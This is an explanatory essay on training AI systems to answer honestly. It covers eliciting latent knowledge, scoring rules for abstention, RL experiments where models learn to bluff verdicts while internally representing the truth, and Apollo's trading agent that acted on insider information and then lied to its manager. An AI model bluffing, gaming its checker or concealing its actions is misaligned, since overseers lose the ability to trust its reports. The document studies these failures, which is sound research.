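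*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more elaborate example, in which an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. But a plan that places a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict the video correctly, so it contains the information people need. That information is latent, meaning that people cannot observe it directly.

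The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter might instead learn to predict what a person would say, which would give the same answers on the training scenes. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space. An honest reporter would find the diamond's location and translate it into terms people use, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human-predicting reporter would start from the predicted video and infer what a person who watched it would conclude.

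Christiano had several reasons to fear that training would produce a human-predicting reporter:

- **Wrong labels.** People make mistakes, and only the human-predicting reporter reproduces them. If 1% of the labels are wrong in predictable ways, an honest reporter can at best treat the errors as noise, which costs it about 0.08 bits per label. After 125,000 labels, the total is about 10,000 bits, so the data favour the human-predicting reporter by roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1.
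- **Reuse.** A system that already predicts people's behaviour has most of the machinery for predicting their answers. To answer honestly, it also needs a translation from its internal concepts into language. Christiano's illustrative figures are 1,000 extra bits of description for the human-predicting reporter and 10,000 for the honest one.
- **Unfamiliar concepts.** The more the system's way of representing the world differs from ours, the longer that translation has to be.

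The effect of wrong labels was already known from language models. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. It calls these errors "imitative falsehoods" when a model repeats them, and reports that larger models of the time generally repeated more of them.

Many machine learning researchers were more optimistic than Christiano, because training tends to find simple rules and "answer as well as you can" seems much simpler than "predict what this person would say". But a rule that is short in English may be long when written in terms of a network's internal values, which weakens this argument.

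But the same consideration can favour honesty. A system that can predict what people say must already contain a lot of information about what their words refer to, and an honest reporter could use that information too. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to Christiano's work, considers it very plausible that this removes the honest reporter's disadvantage, but describes two cases where it wouldn't. The system might represent people as collections of neurons, with no usable account of language, or its account of language might include human errors, which an "honest" reporter would inherit.

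So simplicity could favour either reporter, depending on how the network represents people. The optimists' reply also doesn't address wrong labels. In a large enough dataset, even a low rate of predictable errors outweighs any fixed advantage in simplicity.

### Labels that catch the clerk's mistakes

Christiano's proposed fix uses two ways of labelling. The quick way is to ask the clerk, and the thorough way is to review the footage, question several people, get help from AI tools, and work out what happened. The training data includes some cases in which the thorough process caught an error in the quick one, and a reporter that predicts the clerk's answer gets these cases wrong.

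The weakness is that a reporter can learn to predict the resource-intensive process instead of answering honestly, and will then repeat that process's errors. By Christiano's figures, predicting the process takes about 2,000 bits, still far fewer than the 10,000 for honesty.

Christiano therefore added a second device to offset the honest reporter's extra length. The system has two outputs, one honest and one human-predicting, which must agree on a set of reliable examples. Specifying both outputs takes 11,000 bits. But very few of the possible ways people might use language would make the outputs agree, so requiring agreement rules out most of them and shortens the description of people by about 10,000 bits. The net addition is 1,000 bits, less than the 2,000 for predicting the expensive process.

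This calculation depends on optimistic assumptions, and *Answering questions honestly* describes ways the two-output device can fail. A system can use the agreement requirement to save bits on something else, such as keeping its picture of the world consistent, and remain human-predicting. A revised version required agreement only on questions people should be able to understand. The way to meet that requirement with the fewest bits may be to represent people as understanding nothing, which the post calls the "rocks for brains" problem. These objections don't apply to the corrected labels, which remain useful even if they can't guarantee honesty.

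Christiano and colleagues tried other ways to improve the labels, and each met a similar obstacle. In one version, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and supplies the labels. Suppose the software has 100 weaknesses that people could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that predicts this observer's answer would be wrong, but one that predicts a more careful observer, who checks all 100, would be right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI research assistants could widen people's understanding, but training might find useful patterns faster than the assistants could explain them.

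*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. If a reviewer who sees only a model's output could have written the training labels, the model can succeed by simulating that reviewer. The model that writes the labels is therefore also given the hidden instructions behind each response, including whether they were meant to bias it. This prevents the trained model from succeeding by simulating an uninformed reviewer, but it could still simulate one who has seen the instructions.

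Another option is to leave the labels flawed and tell the model how flawed they are. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correctly objecting to a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the grader's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers told the model that its grader was not suggestible at all, a setting that had not appeared in training.

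Wrongful agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels, and shuffled labels gave no benefit. But three of the nine runs failed. The test also favoured the method because the researchers knew exactly how unreliable the grader was, whereas people in the diamond example don't know when the camera image is misleading.

### Letting people learn from the data

Imitative generalisation lets the system predict human answers, but tries to give the human everything the system could have learned from the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the method using photographs of dogs.

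In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. A network might learn that a husky is a wolf-like dog, or that "husky" means a lot of white pixels at the bottom of the picture. Both rules fit the data, but they disagree about a husky on grass. A person would find the first rule far more plausible, and the method uses that judgement. It searches for a set of instructions, z, that maximises

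ln P_H(z) + Σ ln P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labels. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who accepted the instructions would assign to label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. Models trained on human judgements estimate both, since nobody could assess every candidate by hand.

Suppose there are 100 photographs, and each rule gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Both rules then score −10.5 on the sum. If a person gives the wolf-like rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in a million, the totals are −15.1 and −24.4, so the wolf-like rule has the higher total. People then use that rule to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model doesn't have to extrapolate from snow to grass, because the people have already done so.

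If this worked, there would be no reason to fear a human-predicting reporter, since the human it predicts would know what the system knows. But it is hard to find a suitable form for z. Written instructions containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, and it is not clear that words could convey what a network has learned about protein folding. Searching through long texts is also hard, because there is no gradient to follow.

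The post suggests using a neural network with notes on what its parts do. But the search might attach the note "detects huskies" to a part that detects snow, and the notes would fit the training data as well as accurate ones. The method then relies on people noticing that the "husky detector" doesn't respond to ears or fur.

Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The z that predicts best may not mention diamonds or robbers at all. They compare it to the source code of the universe, which would predict everything, but someone who wanted to know whether the diamond had gone would still have to find the diamond in the code. The translation problem that made honest reporting hard would remain, but people would have to solve it instead of the network.

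### A theorem about training on answers alone

Friedl, Ward and colleagues expressed this discussion mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). Their main example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. They draw it as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, circles stand for facts, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the reward.

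The report contains measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from these measurements and from the question to the system's answer. Whether the sun was shining affects the measurements but isn't in the report. The developers didn't observe the sunshine either, so no arrow can run from it to the reward. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature but can't check an answer about the sun.

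Their definition of honesty is a formal version of the one used so far. When someone asks about a fact Y, the answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. If that model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, "sunny" is the honest answer whatever the sky looked like.

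This definition covers what the system asserts but not how sure it sounds. In the four-bay example, a model that always said "bay 1" without hedging would count as honest, although it would be wrong 60% of the time. Friedl and colleagues defined honesty this way because language models mostly make plain assertions. The definition therefore fits the human-predicting reporter well, but it doesn't cover the unfounded confidence that comes from imitating someone better informed.

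Honest and truthful answers can differ for two reasons. The system may have inadequate information, as with the mislabelled parcel, or it may have adequate information but a wrong picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a football referee who wrongly suspects perfectly accurate assistants of taking bribes and overrules them.

One theorem shows that honest and truthful answers coincide when the observations determine the true answer with certainty and the system is capable enough. An earlier theorem shows that, in most environments of a suitable kind, a system whose choices are close to optimal under every change of conditions must have a nearly correct model of its world. Once that model is accurate enough to give the true answer a probability above one half, the system's best guess is the truth.

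Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the information is incomplete. With a perfect checker, as in the simulated depot, a system gets the most reward by always giving the answer it considers most probable. Problems arise when the checker can make mistakes.

Suppose the checker makes mistakes during training and the system can predict them. Then, for at least one question, the answer the checker will probably accept differs from the answer that is probably true. Because reward depends on the checker, every system that maximises reward gives the answer the checker will probably accept. This is the strongest form of Christiano's point about wrong labels.

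The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof is short:

1. Consider two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer the checker believes.
2. In training the checker is always right, so exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals.
3. Take a system that is perfect at matching the checker in all situations. In training it is also perfect by the standard of honesty.
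4. Somewhere outside training, the checker is wrong. There the system gives the checker's answer instead of its own best guess.
5. A training method that is indifferent between systems that are optimal in training may produce this one.

One of their examples is a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels simple programs correctly but would miss a subtle fault in a harder one. Training the model on the labels for simple programs does not determine whether it will report that fault or repeat the engineer's mistaken verdict.

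### What the theorem leaves open

Most of the result depends on step 5, which is an assumption. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, but the formal theorem applies to training that favours none of the systems that do equally well over the others. Real training favours some solutions because of the network's design, its starting point and the simplicity of the rule. Christiano and the optimists disagreed about these biases, and the theorem doesn't show which reporter they favour.

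The theorem rules out only certainty of honesty, so it is consistent with a method that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000, and with one that never does. A similar proof would show that training on photographs of huskies on snow cannot guarantee a classifier that recognises huskies, yet many classifiers do cope with new backgrounds. The result for predictable mistakes is more worrying in practice, because real labels do contain errors and the result makes dishonesty the best policy, not just a possible one. Even so, it applies to optimal systems, and a real system may not learn its graders' errors well enough to exploit them.

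Another possibility is to use more than behaviour. Developers can read a network's internal values, and Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which those values helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. Using them to train an honest reporter is harder. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, ran a contest for solutions to the diamond problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main approaches among the 197 proposals, many of which used the predictor's internal state, and gives a counterexample to each:

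- **Reward answers that change when the internal state changes but the video doesn't.** An honest reporter's answers would differ between a real diamond and a picture of one. But a human-predicting reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers, and choose among the stories that would fit the video.
- **Limit how many internal values the reporter can read.** An honest reporter might need only a few values about the diamond itself. In some cases, however, it takes fewer values to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
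- **Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the internal state.** Honest answers carry useful information. But a reporter could hide the same information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

The organisation gave 32 prizes for proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published. It wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable network where a proposal failed was enough to rule it out. A method that fails this standard might still work on the networks people actually build.

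Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools that interpret a network's internals to provide feedback during training. The tool would then be the checker. If the tool is right in every training case but wrong in some others, a system could learn to satisfy the tool, just as it could learn to satisfy a person.

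## Honesty when a checker rewards the answer

In a simulated depot, the checker doesn't make this kind of mistake, because it compares each report with the parcel's recorded position instead of a clerk's opinion. A model trained on the checker's scores gains nothing by learning what the clerks get wrong.

However, this advantage applies only to questions the record can answer, and someone still has to decide how much to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Either problem can train a model to make unsupported claims, even if the checker is never wrong.

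### What "I don't know" should earn

In the example with four bays, a model that copied the clerks was right 30% of the time. Suppose the simulator instead gives a reward of 1 for naming the right bay and 0 for anything else. "Bay 1", the most likely answer, gets an average reward of 0.4 and "I don't know" gets 0, so training produces a model that always says "bay 1". This model is right more often than the imitator, but it never expresses uncertainty.

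Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any test that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining also rewards guessing. Whatever the model believes, some guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, methods and models, so the pressure to guess extends well beyond any one reward function.

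There are also many facts that models can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model that matches the frequencies of its training text can be used to test whether a statement is valid, since it should give valid statements a higher probability. Roughly, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice that test's error rate. The test does worst on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

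A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, as long as abstaining pays. Some exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, and the same rule works for models. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect

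c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero only when c is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is 70% confident would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know". At 80% confidence it would earn 0.2 and should answer. If the examiner sets t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs only 1, and the model that is 70% confident earns 0.4 by answering. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would already pay at 70% confidence.)

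The rule can also be written as a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" earns t. With t = 0.75, the model that is 70% confident abstains, as before, because its expected reward for answering is only 0.7.

No single value of t suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when they carry a large penalty.

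Two of their examples show how scoring by accuracy can favor models that make more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The second example is a simple method for reducing false answers, tested on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The method reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it.

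The rule specifies which behaviour gets the best score, but training may not produce that behaviour, particularly if the model can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones.

### Training with three outcomes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the t = 0.5 version of the rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

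If six of the eight answers in a group are wrong and two are "I don't know", a reward of −1 for everything except a right answer gives all eight the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-outcome reward, the average is −0.75. Each "I don't know" is 0.75 above that average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. Nobody has to find out beforehand what the model knows, because its failed attempts provide that information.

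The models were trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows CRAG results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents, some of them unhelpful.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions the model couldn't answer | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
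| RL, right or not | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

RL that rewarded only right answers gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The three-outcome reward halved the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about four points. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the three-outcome model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained by ordinary SFT or by RL that rewarded only right answers got nearly all of them wrong.

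Abstaining also carried over better to a different subject after training with three outcomes than after imitation. To train the imitation model in the third row of the table, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target wherever all 256 were wrong. On grade-school arithmetic, that model said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems. The model trained with three outcomes said it to 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. SFT can teach a model to admit ignorance, as Kang and colleagues found, but here the model overgeneralised "I don't know".

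Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 was best. However, they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what training with the 0 reward optimizes. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with the 0.5 reward scores 51.6 and the model trained with the 0 reward scores 49.2. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that the best penalty depends on how the model is used.

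### A verdict that no test can confirm

In these experiments, the checker could grade every answer because each question came with a reference answer. Many true statements are harder to confirm. If the depot assistant says that a parcel is in bay 3, a camera can verify it, but somebody would have to search the whole building to confirm that the parcel isn't there.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what RL does to a model when only one of two verdicts can earn its reward through a check. Their motivating example is a model that judges whether a program is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a computer can run the program to confirm this. It can also answer CORRECT, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. Three quantities describe the reward:

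- **b** is the payment for saying CORRECT, which the model gets whether or not the program has a bug.
- **r** is the payment for saying BUGGY with a counterexample that the checker accepts. A rejected counterexample earns nothing.
- **p** is the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs that the checker accepts.

Saying CORRECT about a buggy program is what Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff, and it earns b every time. An honest attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average. The attempt therefore pays better when

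pr/b > 1.

Most of their experiments use logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog. A puzzle might give p1 and p2 as facts, with the rules that p1 and p2 together imply p3 and that p3 implies p4. The model has to decide whether p4 follows. Here p4 follows, but it wouldn't if the second rule were changed so that p4 requires p6. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow.

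A program can check either kind of certificate, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so that it would work like CORRECT and bluffing would be rewarded. When they rewarded only accepted certificates, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. A developer can avoid the problem this way if the task allows a certificate for both verdicts. For tasks like judging programs, where one verdict has no certificate, some unchecked reward is hard to avoid, because a model that is never rewarded for CORRECT has no incentive to give that answer.

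Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of underivable puzzles that the model calls underivable, or the share of buggy programs that it calls buggy. Strictly, this measures whether the verdict is true. A model that had lost the ability to spot bugs would also score badly, so they needed separate evidence that the models were bluffing.

### Checker and lottery

Their first Datalog model had p = 0.77, and they set b to 0.6, so the break-even reward for a certificate is 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78.

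With r = 0.621, an attempt earns 0.48 on average and a bluff earns 0.6, so pr/b is about 0.80. In a GRPO group of four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.54. The bluffs are 0.06 above it and the attempts 0.06 below, so training makes bluffing more common. With r = 0.831, an attempt earns 0.64 on average, pr/b is 1.07, and training on the same mix makes attempts more common.

This calculation treats p as fixed, but a model can get better at writing certificates. To test whether this matters, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gives an UNDERIVABLE verdict a reward of r with probability 0.77, regardless of the certificate. Both give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rises as the certificates improve.

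| Payment r | pr/b at the start | Final honesty, checker | Final honesty, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.80 | 0% (both seeds) | 0% |
| 0.722 | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four seeds) | 0% to 1% (four seeds) |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 2.329 | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

A seed here is a repeat of the run with the training data in a different order. The runs lasted 100 training steps, except those with r = 0.737, which lasted 160.

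The break-even rule correctly predicts the first row and the last two. In the rows between, bluffing earned more reward at the start of training, but most of the models trained with the checker ended up honest. With r = 0.737, an attempt earns more reward than a bluff once the model's acceptance rate passes 0.6/0.737, or 0.81. During training with the checker, the rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87. With r = 0.621, the rate would have had to reach 0.97, and no run came close.

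The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. A model improves its certificates only by attempting them, and as long as bluffs earn a higher reward, each step makes attempts rarer. If attempts stop before they earn more than bluffs, the checker has none left to reward. With r = 0.722, the result was largely luck. The two seeds were equally honest and had equally good certificates through step 30, but one ended at 76% and the other at 35%.

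A rising acceptance rate could also mean that the model had stopped attempting the puzzles it found hard. The researchers tested this by comparing each attempt with the original model's success on the same puzzle. Of a 12-point gain with r = 0.737, about 11 points came from better certificates and 1 from choosing easier puzzles.

They also recorded a prediction before running one of the experiments. A second Datalog model worked on puzzles with longer proofs, started with p = 0.66, and trained at pr/b = 0.92. Their simulation gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and it predicted that every lottery run would collapse. All three lottery runs did collapse. The three checked runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, well above the lottery runs, as the simulation had also predicted. This is only a modest test of the theory, because the most likely forecast for the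 checked runs was that they would end below 60%.

### When a model abstains on everything

The same reasoning applies to "I don't know", which also earns a guaranteed reward without a check. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school arithmetic, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. GRPO only compares rewards with the group's average, so adding λ to every reward doesn't change what the model learns. Abstaining then earns λ, a right answer earns 1 + λ and a wrong one earns 0. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

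At four times that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Both runs with this penalty ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. A model that says "I don't know" to those problems is also being dishonest, because it understates what it can do.

Kalai and colleagues' rule applied throughout, and it rewarded answering those easy problems. But training doesn't adjust each question separately. "I don't know" scored better on most problems, and as the model learned to say it there, it also began saying it on problems where answering would have scored better. At a penalty of about 2.9, which corresponds to t = 0.75, the model instead answered too often. It still answered 94% of the problems, and it abstained on only 11% of those it had originally solved in no more than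 five of eight attempts. Some of those answers may have been justified by then, since its accuracy had improved during training.

TruthRL's model learned to abstain more selectively, perhaps partly because the penalty for wrong answers was milder. Before training, about 53% of the answers it gave were right. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, so neither answering nor abstaining had much of an overall advantage. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues used a form of GRPO that also divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which shifts the break-even point.

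### The pull of the correct programs

The break-even rule considers only buggy programs. In training, the model also sees correct ones, where CORRECT is the right answer. Learning to say CORRECT about those makes the model likelier to say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty takes this into account:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

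The symbols have these meanings:

- **p̃** is the acceptance rate p, weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- **W_t** and **W_o** measure how undecided the model is about buggy programs and correct programs respectively. If it says BUGGY with probability h, a program adds h(1 − h) to the total. A program on which the model is evenly split adds 0.25, and one on which it always gives the same verdict adds nothing.
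- **c** is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on correct programs.
- **s** is how far learning from correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to the effect of learning from other buggy programs.

In Datalog, derivable puzzles replace correct programs and underivable puzzles replace buggy ones. For the model with p = 0.77, the researchers measured s = 1.03 and found that W_o was 1.57 times W_t. With c about 1 and b = 0.6, κ is 2.7, so honesty would rise from the first step only if p̃r/b exceeded 3.7. With r = 0.831, p̃r/b was only about 1.1.

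Even so, the runs with that reward ended honest. Honesty first fell from 99%, to as low as 84% in one run, and then recovered to 94% and 96%. The dip ended because the model soon gave the same verdict every time on each derivable puzzle. All the answers in a group then received about the same reward, so the group had no further effect on the verdict. W_o and κ had fallen close to zero after 13 to 18 steps, which left only the comparison of pr with b. Honesty did not start rising until around step 30, partly because the training algorithm keeps moving for a while in the direction of its recent steps.

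The dip was much deeper on real code. The researchers planted single errors in short Python programs and trained two models to judge them, including a 3-billion-parameter coding model with p = 0.735. The reward for answering CORRECT was b on every program, even those with planted bugs, as if the tests had missed the bugs. Under the condition, the payoff ratio at which honesty would rise from the start was about 2.1.

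| Coding model | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66% | 80% |
| pr/b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| pr/b = 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% |
| pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% |
| pr/b = 1.25, trained on buggy programs only | 100% | 0% |

The last row is from step 30, and the rows for the other trained models are from step 100. At a ratio of 1.25, the model had stopped reporting bugs altogether by step 30, and a developer who looked at it then would have concluded that the reward had failed. It was still recovering when the run ended.

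Training on buggy programs alone removed the pull towards answering CORRECT, and the dip disappeared. But nothing then stopped the model from calling every program buggy, and by step 30 it was doing so. At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was so high that the model also began to report bugs in correct programs. It called only 45% of the correct programs correct, down from 80%. For the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the figure fell from 74% to 52%.

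Across all the programs, half of which had bugs, the coding model's verdicts were right 73% of the time before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. A ratio of 3 still counts as an improvement by Bottman and Oblomkov's definition of honesty, because both models caught far more of the bugs. A developer who looked only at the bug reports would therefore have chosen the least accurate of the three versions of the coding model.

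The theory predicts this harm above a ratio of about 2.2, just above the 2.1 needed to avoid the dip. The runs at 2 and 3 fit that prediction, but there was only one run per model at each ratio, so the evidence doesn't locate the limit precisely.

### Paying generously and then cutting

The early dip and the race that follows it suggest lowering the reward for accepted certificates during training. A developer can start with a high reward, so that the model keeps attempting certificates while it improves and becomes sure about the other kind of case. Once the model's acceptance rate is high enough that attempts would earn more than bluffs even at a lower reward, the developer cuts the reward to that level.

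The researchers trained the first Datalog model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3 and then reduced r to 0.737. The acceptance rate had risen to 0.866 by then, so pr/b was 1.06 instead of the 0.95 it would have been for the original model. Over the next 100 steps, honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. In the four runs that used the lower r from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

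The checker contributed to this. When a lottery replaced the checker in the generous phase, the model stayed honest for the phase's 100 steps, but its acceptance rate didn't rise. After the cut, with the checker back in place, honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

The schedule made a bigger difference on the puzzles with longer proofs. For these puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only accepted certificates, which raised the acceptance rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs then started from the resulting model, with the reward set at a level where the original model had a ratio of 0.92. Their honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. In the three runs that started from the original model, honesty had dropped to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended between 20% and 47%.

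These effects are large, but for each type of puzzle they come from a single model trained with a high reward. The researchers didn't test the schedule on code, where it would be most useful because a high reward makes the verdicts on correct programs worse. The high-reward phase could itself cause that harm, and it isn't clear that cutting the reward afterwards would reverse it.

All the models in the study were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps on logic puzzles, short Python programs or school arithmetic. The comparison of pr with b should also apply to larger models, because it follows from how GRPO compares rewards. Researchers would need new measurements to find out how fast a larger model would improve and how much learning on one kind of case would affect its behaviour on another. A developer can still measure p before training, which gives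 an early warning if a reward favours bluffing.

### What the collapsed models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to test whether the collapsed models could no longer recognise underivable puzzles or had only stopped reporting them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of a network's internal values with a cutoff. They fitted the probe to the first Datalog model before RL, where it distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to the RL-trained models.

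The ten collapsed models that had started from this one answered DERIVABLE to nearly every puzzle, but the probe still separated the two kinds. Given one random puzzle of each kind, it scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the models still represented the difference but had stopped reporting it, which fits the definition of dishonesty better than that of a mistake. It is weaker evidence about what the models took to be most probable, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use in choosing its answer.

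The probe's scores had also shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in agreement with the models' false answers. A developer who had fitted the probe before training and used it as a lie detector afterwards would have missed most of the bluffs. Moving the cutoff fixes this, but choosing a new one requires puzzles with known answers. Developers can generate any number of these for a simulated task, but they have no labels for bugs that every test misses.

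## Agents' reports about their own actions

An assistant that acts also has to report on its own actions. Suppose the depot assistant writes, "I checked all four bays and the parcel isn't there." The simulator can compare the claim about the parcel with its recorded position, but only a log of the assistant's movements can confirm that it checked the bays. If the assistant looked in one bay and guessed the rest correctly, a checker that looks only at the parcel's position will also reward the false claim that it checked all four. The assistant's reasons are even harder to check. If it instead says that it skipped bay 3 because the aisle was blocked, the log can confirm that it skipped the bay, but not why.

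Human answers don't help much in teaching a model to report its own actions accurately. A model can copy "checked the shelf" from the clerks without having checked, just as it can copy their certainty. The records also contain few notes like "I stopped after bay 2" and no examples of a language model describing its own use of tools.

### The trading agent of 2023

*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a well-known early example by Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo presented the work at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm that had been losing money for several quarters. Alpha received a message about a surprise merger that would raise a company's share price, with a warning that management would not be happy if it traded on this information.

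Alpha first decided that the trade was too risky. Further messages said that the announcement was only hours away, that an industry downturn could put the firm out of business, and that everyone was counting on Alpha. It concluded that doing nothing was riskier, and traded. In a separate chat, it told its manager, Amy, that it had relied on market information and internal discussion. When she asked directly whether it had known about the merger, Alpha said it had not.

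Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that GPT-4 behaved this way consistently. But Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explained in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that the researchers had to search for a scenario that produced the behaviour.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Agents Collude* with seven open models, five kinds of pressure and four sets of instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless. None of the instructions told the agent to use the tip or hide it. A single agent made the trade in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of all runs, or about 88% of those in which it traded, the agent also concealed the reason in its report and kept up the deception when questioned.

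Teams of three agents traded in 68.2% of runs. They deceived to the end in 62.2% of all runs, or about 91% of the runs with a trade. Working in a team therefore made the trade much more likely but had little effect on what the agents said about it afterwards.

### Reports on ordinary work

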